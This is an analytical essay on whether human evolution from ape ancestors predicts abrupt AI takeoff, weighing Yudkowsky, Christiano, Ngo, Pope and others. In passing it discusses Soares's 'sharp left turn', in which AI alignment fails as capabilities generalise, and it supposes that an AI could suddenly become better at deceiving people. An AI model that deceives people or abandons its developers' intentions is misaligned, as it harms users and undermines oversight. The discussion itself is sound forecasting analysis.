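If better algorithms caused the growth, the benefits of thinking can't have flattened out as fast as a logarithm does, though they could still have diminished. In the second row, the animal ends up doing sixteen times as much thinking for only four times the benefit.

The second row also allows a brain four times as large with no change in algorithms, if c falls by half. Food that is easier to get would lower c, because spare energy is worth less to a well-fed animal. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking may have done this for human ancestors. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, great apes use about 9 per cent of their calories on their brains and spend up to eight hours a day finding food. Herculano-Houzel estimates that *Homo habilis* had about 40 billion neurons and that *Homo erectus*, after cooking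 began, had about 60 billion. The timing is uncertain, because the magazine dates the first cooking to about 1.5 million years ago, nearly twice as long ago as the earliest certain use of fire.

Food that was easier to get also weakens Yudkowsky's argument from speed, because a species that can't feed a larger brain won't evolve one quickly, however useful it would be. Thinking could also have become more valuable as there was more to learn from others. The growth of the brain is therefore good evidence that the benefits of a larger brain outweighed its drawbacks, but much weaker evidence that better algorithms were the reason.

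### No scaling curve

In *New report*, the post that introduced the paper, Yudkowsky says that brain growth is evidence of rising fitness returns on brain size, but not direct evidence of how much intelligence a given increase in size produces.

One reason is that the argument conflates two steps, from a larger brain to better thinking and from better thinking to more surviving children. John von Neumann, the mathematician Yudkowsky uses as his example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child. Fossils don't show how much of the return came from each step.

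Yudkowsky uses a factor of four for the difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees, but that figure doesn't limit the returns to larger brains. Babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal, so evolution might have stopped there even if a larger brain would have been far more capable. Yudkowsky doubts that humans are at this limit, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now. He concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolution.

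Differences among living people are weak evidence about the returns on scaling. Von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person without a brain twice as large, so something other than size presumably made the difference. Some people have brains 25 per cent larger than average and are not superintelligent, so that much extra size can't be enough for superintelligence.

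Yudkowsky does draw one quantitative conclusion, that human intelligence did not require a hundred times as much brain as *Australopithecus* had. He uses this to argue against models in which every equal gain in ability requires multiplying the hardware again. But a single increase in brain size can't rule out such a model. If each quadrupling of the brain added one unit of ability, the first quadrupling would look like the human case, and three more units would take a brain 64 times the size of a human's.

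Hardware and algorithms also make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to paying $1 million for an innovation that makes everything a company does 1 per cent better, which is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but a great one for a $1 billion company. A huge addition of computing power alone might therefore lead an AI to begin improving itself rapidly. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely that is, and he calls it "entirely pointless" to predict the arrival of AI from growth in computing power alone. He also wrote in 2013 that AI's history had mostly been about software, a claim that has been harder to maintain since GPT-3.

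### Did evolution get less for its effort?

Natural selection changed more than brain size. Yudkowsky also asks whether a given amount of selection produced less and less intelligence as hominins became smarter. If it had, later advances should have taken far longer than earlier ones. On his rough dates, *Homo erectus* came 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* 1.8 million years after that. He concedes that these are only three named points in the fossil record and that nobody has measured the cognitive distances between them. But brain sizes, tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech seem to him to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate.

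He adds that if returns had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader. Millions of species are poisonous, and none is so far ahead that it has displaced the rest. By this reasoning, chimpanzees should have developed a simple form of language while hominins were slowly working out complex grammar. However, Neanderthals were close competitors to humans until quite recently, and human expansion may have caused their disappearance. The present gap between humans and the next species is therefore poor evidence about how hard each step was.

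A more serious worry is that selection on brains became much stronger over time, in which case steady progress could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky replies with two formulas from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so, while one with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes 8,750 generations. If each improvement in thinking had helped much less than the one before, evolution would almost have stopped.

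The formulas apply to fitness, though, and fitness depends on doing better than rivals. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection can give a disproportionate reproductive advantage to whoever seems slightly smarter than the others, and he says an AI working on a scientific problem would not get this part of the return. The exception may be wider than he suggests, because a hominin who was slightly better at deceiving rivals could also have had many more children without being much better at solving other problems. Fitness returns could therefore stay high while gains in general problem-solving became smaller. Yudkowsky's case against sharply diminishing returns is reasonable, but the record is too thin to rule out moderately diminishing returns.

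### The costs of a larger brain

Human brains have apparently stopped growing, and what this means for AI depends on the constraints that stopped them. Energy is one constraint, and *Evolution of the human brain* reviews geometric and biophysical ones, including wiring. Scientific American reports that communication takes four fifths of the energy used in the human cortex. In most mammals, neurons become larger and farther apart as brains grow, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 per cent to its speed. Larger brains therefore devote more of their volume to wiring and keep fewer direct connections between distant regions. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks it very likely that adding neurons brings diminishing returns.

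Primates partly avoid the problem because most of their neurons stay small even in large brains, but neurons can't shrink much further. The proteins that start a nerve signal sometimes open at random, and a very thin fibre has so few of them that a single opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

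Engineers face similar problems. Signals take time to travel between chips, and one stray atom can change how a very small transistor behaves. But childbirth and food supply don't limit the size of a data centre, and its owners can redesign the parts. The brain's limits are therefore weak evidence about where returns on AI hardware will end. They do show that adding processing units may bring less than proportional gains when the units have to communicate.

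### Growth in economies and research

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, prefers to extrapolate from past changes in economic growth. Output grew much faster after farming spread, and faster still after the industrial revolution. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expects another such change, after which the economy would double every one to twelve months. Yudkowsky also attributes to him, without Hanson's confirmation, the view that any one AI would contribute little compared with an economy of billions of people.

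The past accelerations in growth happened with human brains much as they are now, so growth can speed up enormously without any improvement in the individual mind. Yudkowsky answers that farmers and factory owners could not use their gains to get faster neurons or better brain algorithms, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and software. He also objects that everyone chooses a different precedent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from the improvement of computer chips, and another writer classes the whole idea with prophecies of a new world, none of which has come true. But AI development differs from hominin evolution at least as much as it differs from the spread of farming, so Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument is useful only if the mechanism he infers from hominin evolution also applies to machines.

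In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that returns on research usually fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of eighteen. Bottlenecks also reduce returns. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast.

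Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

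Whether gains are linear depends on the unit, however. On the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, increasing tenfold each time. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so we can't settle whether returns diminish or say how many times more intelligent humans are than chimpanzees.

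Progress could also accelerate despite diminishing returns. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. If each doubling also lets the AI do four times as much research in the same time, the next two doublings take 6 and 3 months. If it lets the AI do only one and a half times as much, they take about 16 and 21 months. Thorstad's examples show that research gets harder, but people did the research in most of them, so they don't show which scenario is closer to the truth for AI.

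Thorstad doesn't discuss chimpanzees, but one of his objections applies to the comparison between them and humans. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in designers' abilities produce large differences in what they design, citing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this example is one point on a curve, taken from the early days of computing when discoveries were easiest, and cannot show that returns stay high. The step from chimpanzee to human is also one point, so at most it shows that returns were high at that step.

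### Fourfold steps in training compute

AI developers have now increased their hardware by more than the difference between human and chimpanzee brains, several times over. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The table's GPT-3 figure comes from Gwern's essay, and its figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| | Training compute (operations) | Increase | Fourfold steps |
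|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | about 64 times | 3 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 25 times | 2.3 |

Tests show nothing like the gains we would expect if a fourfold increase in compute made as much difference as going from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. GPT-4 would then be three such steps above GPT-3, and Grok 4 more than two above GPT-4. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. That is a large improvement, but GPT-4 could already write programs and explain legal documents, and the newer models do much of the same work better. Some of the improvement also came from new training methods, so the extra compute alone achieved less than the scores suggest. The Epoch Capabilities Index can't test the analogy directly, because it has no score for chimpanzees.

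AI may not yet have reached the part of the curve where a fourfold increase matters so much, but the brain comparison gives no way to predict where that part begins.

Measurements on AI models are more informative. OpenAI's researchers found in 2020 that prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−0.048), where C is training compute. A fourfold increase in compute reduces the error by about 6 per cent, and a 25-fold increase reduces it by about 14 per cent. If Gwern is right about the last bits of error, even such small reductions could bring important abilities. But he also says that he knew of no quantitative prediction of what GPT-3 would be able to do, and he could not say what larger models would learn.

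Gwern estimated, in a calculation he calls irresponsible, that matching human error in predicting text would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or more than ten fourfold steps. Grok 4 is only about five steps above GPT-3. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues already gave GPT-5, from the same year as Grok 4, full marks for reading and writing. Prediction error is evidently not a reliable guide to when a model will match people at a particular task.

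Another problem with the brain comparison is that neurons, parameters and training compute are different quantities. Parameters are more like the connections between neurons than like neurons. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) puts the brain's two main language areas at 400 to 700 million neurons and counts these as 400 to 700 billion parameters, or a thousand per neuron. Google's PaLM had 540 billion, so on a naive comparison of parameter counts it should have been about as good at language as people are. If the true figure were ten thousand per neuron, PaLM would have had only about a tenth of the parameters it needed to match people. Nobody knows the correct conversion rate, or whether a single rate would work.

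The compute needed to train a model like GPT-3 is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. A developer with 25 times as much compute might therefore use five times as many parameters and five times as much text. If a brain 3.3 times larger corresponds to 3.3 times as many parameters, and the amount of text grows by the same factor, one step from chimpanzee to human takes about 11 times the compute. By this count, the increase in compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is about 1.3 steps, not 2.3.

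The closest counterpart to training compute in an animal would be all the computation its brain does during the years in which it learns. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and take longer to mature, so the human-to-chimpanzee ratio of this computation must be higher than the ratio of brain sizes. Human children also learn from speech and teaching that wild chimpanzees never receive, whereas GPT-3 and its successors all learned from human writing.

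## Does the speed of human evolution suggest that AI will improve abruptly?

Animals have had nervous systems for some 600 million years, and for nearly all of that time none made anything more elaborate than a nest or a dam. Then, within six or seven million years of splitting from the chimpanzee line, the human lineage reached the moon. Yudkowsky and others treat this as a precedent for an abrupt takeoff. If evolution produced so much so quickly after such a long period of slow improvement, AI developers may also see years of modest progress end in a sudden jump.

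Human evolution gives no timescale for AI. Nothing justifies converting evolutionary time into research time, and even if we did, the supposed speed would depend heavily on when the jump began. The six million years or so since the human and chimpanzee lineages split are about 1 per cent of the history of nervous systems, and 1 per cent of the seventy years since AI became a field of research is about eight months. If the jump began with farming some 10,000 years ago, the same calculation gives about ten hours.

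People who watch for a jump in AI have a similar difficulty. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* notes that it is often unclear which trajectory to measure, and that a break in a trend can be hard to tell from noise. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) offers one test in *Takeoff speeds*, where he predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy usually grows by 3 to 4 per cent a year, which doubles output in about 20 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19 per cent a year, so even what Christiano calls a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

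### Selecting for usefulness

Christiano accepts that human abilities rose quickly, but he doubts that this is strong evidence about AI. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection was mostly acting on other abilities. Some simple change could easily have made chimpanzees much better at these things, yet gone unselected for millions of years. Even in humans, the benefits of knowledge go largely to the group, and someone who teaches the next generation barely gains from it herself. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so it did little to favour teaching until circumstances changed, and progress measured by technology then looked abrupt.

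AI developers want useful systems from the start. If a small change would make a chimpanzee-level system far more useful, they will presumably make that change as soon as they can, and the system will be worth money long before it matches a person. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, and he expects weaker systems to transform the economy before the most powerful ones arrive.

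This argument applies only to what developers select for. Christiano himself says that features of a technology change rapidly all the time when nobody is optimising them. GPT-3's ability to learn new tasks from a few examples was one such feature. An AI could suddenly become much better at deceiving people while its usefulness to customers rose smoothly.

### Why other animals have so little culture

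In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) examines Christiano's reply by asking why no other species has anything like human culture. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and social skills, such as reading emotions, but seriously lack cultural skills like language, imitation and teaching. Parrots can form words, but they also have no simple language of their own. Ngo considers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

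| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without better general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly even if developers always select for it |
| Selection did not act on the skills directly | 45% | Christiano's reply works |
| The skills are too complex to acquire without better general and social skills | 15% | Some abilities could come quickly once their prerequisites are in place |

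To support the first explanation, Ngo cites simulations by Lewis and Laland in which slightly more accurate copying allowed much more culture to accumulate. He also cites Robin Dunbar's work linking larger brains to larger social groups, where culture may be worth more. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish takes less teaching than building a house, so a species that slowly got better at copying might add skills one at a time, with no jump in the total.

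The second explanation has to account for the barriers to selection. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, speakers can lie, and listeners may never return the favour. But many kinds of altruism have evolved despite such barriers, possibly by starting among relatives, so it is odd that a simple culture didn't too if it would have been so valuable. Ngo still thinks this explanation is the most likely, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

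The third explanation is the hardest to judge. Children learn language very easily, and if this depends on general skills that evolved earlier, chimpanzees may have been a long way from acquiring language. The two explanations that leave room for abrupt progress in AI together get a probability of 55 per cent.

Ngo then questions Christiano's argument on two points. He gives a 50 per cent probability that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and later explained that he meant changes that selection for culture could bring about in, say, 100,000 years. He gives only a 30 per cent probability that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

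He doubts the second mainly because researchers overlook things. They neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early versions. They also don't understand in detail how a trained network works, so they may miss the idea that matters most. And they may train systems on whatever tasks are easiest to measure, hoping that the skills generalise, instead of selecting for usefulness.

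A late discovery can have a larger effect than an early one. If a new idea makes computing power more productive, finding it ten years later means applying it to far more computing power at once. Christiano can point to AI Impacts research that found sudden jumps are rare in other technologies. But Ngo thinks the better comparison is with fields where an essential resource was rapidly getting cheaper, as DNA sequencing was in biology.

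Christiano's reply seems to work only if the answer to both questions is yes. If the answers are independent, Ngo's figures imply a 15 per cent chance that both are yes, and a reader asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each further step into the argument leaves out more of the relevant considerations. His answer is reasonable, since the percentages are guesses about questions he admits are hard to define.

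Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the first question was misconceived. He imagined studying physics for years and then needing abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity. He would learn it much faster than a typical beginner, so a graph of his progress would show a jump in algebra but not in physics. His late start in algebra would not be an oversight, because he had been trying to learn physics. Shah argued that evolution was likewise selecting for reproductive success, not trying and failing to produce culture. He would expect continuous progress even from developers as short-sighted as evolution, if they kept choosing whichever system was more useful.

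Ngo replied that culture eventually greatly helped humans reproduce, so one can equally well describe evolution as selecting for reproductive success and doing it badly. He suggested a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to have progressed furthest towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected their rise to be much smoother than the human one, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. The experiment clarifies the disagreement because the breeder selects for this progress throughout, so any remaining jump would have to come from the abilities themselves.

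### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky believes that the abilities themselves do arrive many at a time. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, he argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless for building nuclear plants because they aren't general, and that it hardly matters what evolution was selecting for. No creature's ancestors could have practised all the skills involved, so only a general mind could acquire them. Since few genes separate humans from chimpanzees, he concluded that some small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it capable in many domains at once. AI developers could find a similar addition.

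He agreed with Christiano that developers who select for generality should get a somewhat different curve from the one evolution produced, and that it is "very plausibly true" that the first general AI systems will be weaker than humans. But he saw no reason why such a system should spend years transforming the economy before someone improved it or gave it a hundred times the computing power.

Yudkowsky's evidence for a small addition is weaker than it sounds. Small genetic changes can greatly enlarge a brain, lengthen childhood or make imitation more accurate, so the small number of genes doesn't show that they added a general method of reasoning. If much of the addition was a capacity for culture, its effects depended on culture accumulating over thousands of years, and a system trained on human writing has already received much of what accumulated.

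The two also disagreed about how technologies usually develop. Christiano's principle is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as much impact. Yudkowsky answered that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions, and that no chimpanzee gets 10 per cent of the way to the moon. These are fair counterexamples to a universal rule, but he chose them because they fit, so they don't show how often technologies develop this way.

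Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear chain reactions is more precise. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, a population of 1,000 falls to fewer than one on average after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows to about 22 million. A tiny difference in design can determine whether a process dies out or grows explosively, and he thinks AI that improves itself could behave similarly.

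How sudden this would be depends on how long a generation lasts. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 1,001 in the next generation, their number doubles every 693 generations. That takes less than a second if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, but 58 years if it lasts a month. Christiano similarly expected AI to double the speed of AI research once, then again perhaps six months later, and then again after three months. On this view, AI overtakes human researchers at about the time it becomes as fast as they are, and the time it takes to double its abilities doesn't drop straight from a year to ten seconds.

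Their remaining disagreement was largely about investment. AlphaGo was much stronger than earlier Go programs, which Christiano attributed to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led. He expected companies to spend so much on developing powerful AI that no such easy gains would be left. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be an unusual prototype from the edge of the field, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Companies have since spent far more on AI, which favours Christiano's view, but heavy spending on one approach doesn't rule out a breakthrough from a neglected one.

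### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares gave the argument a new name in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects a "sharp left turn" when AI systems begin to work really well in domains far from their training, including domains that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He also expects their alignment to fail at that point, meaning they would no longer pursue what their developers intended.

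In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) says he thinks the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Only genes carry improvements forward, and selection changes them slightly in each generation. Once human ancestors could pass on what they had learned, they could make progress without waiting for genetic change.

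Pope estimates the size of the effect. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The calculation assumes that an adjustment in one brain achieves as much as a generation of natural selection, which is hard to check. But even if Pope greatly overestimated the share that culture preserves, and it were only one part in 100 million, culture would still advance about twelve times as fast.

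Chimpanzees also pass on skills such as nut cracking, so the difference is one of degree. This weakens Pope's explanation only slightly, because a species that loses skills as fast as it gains them will not accumulate any. In Pope's account, individual brains improved smoothly throughout human evolution, and the sudden change came when what they learned began to accumulate from one generation to the next.

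AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning in a model, discarding the result, and then making one small change to the next model's design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but saving the earlier work would gain them little, because each model uses so much more computing power than the last. If every model uses four times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only a third as much as the newest, so even reusing that work perfectly would fall far short of a 100,000-fold gain.

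This is probably the best reply to the argument from speed, because it explains the human jump and identifies what an AI project would need to repeat it. It fits the training of AI systems better than their use, though. A deployed model such as GPT-5 can't store new long-term memories, so it may work out something new in a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. Developers can recover some of this learning by saving conversations and training later models on them. But if millions of copies of a model could reliably pool what they learned, AI might get a smaller version of the human jump. How much smaller depends on how much useful learning the copies now lose, which nobody seems to have measured.

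Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other routes. AI systems could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply once they contribute more than people do. They could also gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments far faster than human scientists do. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture because neither would suddenly make use of a huge amount of learning that had been going to waste. Both also allow for experiments along the way.

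A reader of Pope's essay objected that human abilities have risen sharply at least twice. On this view, passing on knowledge might explain modern human behavior, but abilities jumped again once enough people who behaved this way lived together. The long delay before farming makes this a serious objection, since *Homo sapiens* could presumably pass on knowledge for most of that time. Larger populations and the invention of writing may account for the second jump, and Pope says that science works by adding to what each generation can learn from. If so, the bottleneck was removed in several stages, less suddenly than his summary suggests.

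Pope also disputes the claim that alignment will fail. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in AI, and expects no catastrophic interference between any of the techniques and any of the improvements. This offers some reassurance about ordinary progress, but none of the eleven was the kind of jump Soares has in mind. Steven Byrnes's later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy. Byrnes attributes part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI, and is mostly pessimistic.

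### One case, chosen by its outcome

Whatever its cause, the human jump happened once, so it can show that abrupt progress is possible but not how often minds improve this way. Ngo looked for other large leaps in evolution and suggested the origin of many-celled organisms and the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appear in the fossil record. He also considered invasive species, which can spread very quickly, but thought their success came from a change in selection pressures. None of these is a second example of a mind suddenly becoming more general.

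The human case is also not a random sample, because only a species that has made the jump can ask how it happened. Whether apes give rise to a technological species on half of all suitable planets or on one in a billion, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it happened. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this problem, called observer selection, in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Their subject is whether human evolution shows that AI is within reach, and they find that the answer depends partly on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Evidence from other lineages, such as clever birds and octopuses, is less affected, because humans could study the question even if those animals had not become clever.

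Observer selection affects the argument about speed as well. Human ancestors might have needed an improbable combination of mutations within a short time, a possibility Shah mentioned without believing it. If it were true, the jump would be real, but AI developers would have little reason to expect similar luck. The distance between humans and their nearest living rivals is also doubtful evidence of a jump, because culture changes much faster than genes. The first species to accumulate culture without limit will always find the others far behind, even if its own ancestors improved gradually.

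Neither problem changes the fact that human minds evolved from ape minds in at most a few million years.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Part of Christiano's argument has held up well. He predicted that machines would be useful well before they matched a human mind, and companies now pay for systems that lack abilities an animal would need to survive. A chimpanzee that couldn't form lasting memories would starve, but GPT-5 could be useful without them because its users could do the remembering. Ngo noted in 2020 that an organism has to be good at everything it needs to do, whereas people can fill in for whatever an AI can't do. Useful systems therefore arrive earlier and improve more gradually than the history of apes would suggest.

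Broad measures have also risen steadily. For example, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year. Some of this steadiness comes from combining many benchmarks, since a jump on one hardly changes the total. A steady rise in points also doesn't necessarily mean a steady rise in what a system can do in the world.

Scores on a single benchmark can jump while the index climbs at a constant rate. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.4 in Epoch's formula, a model at 136 on the index should score 0.4 per cent, one at 150 should score 50 per cent, and one at 164 should score 99.6 per cent. If the index rises 14 points a year, scores go from near zero to near perfect in two years. Steady progress should produce jumps like this on any test where most problems are about equally hard, so they are poor evidence that some general ability has suddenly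 appeared.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction they disagreed on. It was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky's figure was at least 16 per cent. According to a comment on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, OpenAI announced a gold-medal result on 19 July 2025. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

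Yudkowsky had thought the result twice as likely as Christiano had, so anyone who treats the two forecasts as fair tests of their theories should double their odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he had also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer. The result also followed earlier advances, since by April 2024 a system had solved 27 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist, and AI reached silver-medal standard overall that July. Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but that doesn't mean it improved abruptly.

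Steady progress so far can't refute Yudkowsky's view, because he expects the jump only when someone finds a design that generalises as human minds do. Christiano complained in 2021 that this view predicts wild events at the end and nothing unusual beforehand. This makes the view hard to test, though it could still be true. Christiano's own forecast, that world output will double within four years before it doubles within one, is easier to check, but neither doubling has happened yet.

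## Could the step from chimpanzee to human be repeated above the human level?

If some change turned apes into a species that does science, another change might produce minds as far beyond scientists as scientists are beyond chimpanzees. The usual objection is that the human step was a one-time gain, like learning to talk. People who make this objection disagree about whether the threshold human ancestors crossed was symbolic language, the sharing of knowledge, or the ability to think about anything at all.

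### From nothing to something

Vinding accepts that humans beat chimpanzees at many individual tasks but sees symbolic language and cumulative technology as the main differences. Each was a step from having none to having some, and later progress can only extend it. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets so accurately that a better mind could improve their predictions only slightly. Biologists have already discovered evolution by natural selection, so nobody can discover it again. Humanity already uses hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year, and using more would be a difference in quantity.

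These examples come from subjects that people already understand well. A physicist in 1890 could have made a similar argument, since the theories of the time worked for planets, heat and most of the behaviour of light. Within forty years physicists had discovered radioactivity and developed quantum mechanics, which later made reactors and transistors possible. That was a step from zero to one in physics, and Vinding gives no strong reason to think that no such steps remain.

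Vinding's dates cause a bigger problem. He says the leap came long after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics, but nobody around them knew any, and their descendants built it up over thousands of years at an increasing pace. He concludes that individual brains explain less of the gap than people assume, which fits the evidence on culture. But if people who already had language took tens of thousands of years to reach physics, most of the distance between apes and physicists came from extending what humans had, so on his account extensions can matter as much as the first step.

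### Understanding a greater mind

Vinding also denies that future AI would be as incomprehensible to people as human politics is to chimpanzees. He quotes Robin Hanson, who was answering the claim that people will understand future machines no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson thinks goldfish fail mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can, and he argues that what they have learned from computer science, neuroscience and animal behaviour applies to many possible minds, including some much more capable than their own.

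The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, considers an extreme case, the Matrioshka Brain, an imaginary computer that surrounds a star and runs on its light. Nobody could build one today, but Naam can calculate how much computing it could do before the star burned out, and he knows that the speed of light would delay messages between two such computers. He also expects programs inside it to compete for its finite resources, which would produce parasites and symbiosis much as evolution does.

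Hanson and Naam are right that no chimpanzee understands humans in this way, but they are describing knowledge of general principles and limits. Someone who knows the rules of chess understands the goal of a top program and can confidently predict that it will win. She can't reliably predict its next move, because if she could, she could play as well as it does. People might understand a superior mind to about the same degree. Naam even assumes in his example that physics allows a mind far more powerful than a human one, so the argument from comprehension doesn't establish a limit on what such a mind could do.

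### One per cent over the threshold

Yudkowsky had discussed one-time gains in his 2013 report. He grants that humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so the moon landing is weaker evidence of the power of a single brain than it seems. He compares this to working out how much of an investor's 20 per cent gain came from shares and how much from bonds. The more of human success we attribute to a larger population and writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. The obvious reply is that success needed both, since even chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably not understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, after a million years.

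But if sharing knowledge was the threshold, humans may have only just crossed it. Talking is a slow way to pass on a skill, and most of what a person knows is lost at death. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who can read each other's thoughts, as AI systems might be able to. He suggests that humans could be 1 per cent over the communication threshold rather than 99 per cent.

He then raises an objection to his own suggestion, which is that the first 1 per cent may be worth more than all the rest. He gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces his point. Suppose a civilisation's achievement is the work of one member plus a share, c, of the work of each of the others. With N members:

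Achievement = 1 + c × (N − 1)

| Members | Nothing shared (c = 0) | 1% shared | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | about 10,000 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 | about 1 million | 100 million |

A thousand individuals who share 1 per cent of their work achieve more than 100 million who share nothing, but even if the thousand share everything, they achieve far less than 100 million who share 1 per cent. For the population of 100 million, sharing the first 1 per cent multiplies the result by a million, and sharing the rest multiplies it by only another hundred.

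So crossing the rest of the threshold might bring much less than the first crossing did. A hundredfold gain is still enormous, though. In this model, a million machines that shared everything would match 100 million people, so the outcome depends heavily on how many copies someone can afford to run.

Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press and the later industrial revolution seem to have brought greater returns than speech or writing if most of the gain came with the first crossing. This is a fair question for anyone who thinks the gains are over, but the press came some three centuries before the factories, and many other changes contributed to its effects.

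Machines have already made part of a further step in communication, which is the best evidence that such a step is possible. By copying a trained AI model exactly, developers can transfer all its skills, which no teacher can do for a pupil. How much this copying helps is less clear, because identical copies know the same things, and sharing helps most when each has learned something the others lack.

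### Is human thought already universal?

Another possible threshold is generality. Yudkowsky says that humans can grasp concepts that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a fictional "General Intelligence Theorem", under which a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. In the novel, many human-level minds run on fast computers, but there are no superintelligences because there is no more generality to gain.

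Yudkowsky traces the idea to the Church-Turing thesis. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. Any system that can simulate one can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Even the Game of Life, a set of simple rules for switching the squares of a grid on and off, can do this. If minds had a similar threshold, and humans had crossed it while chimpanzees hadn't, there would be no higher level to reach.

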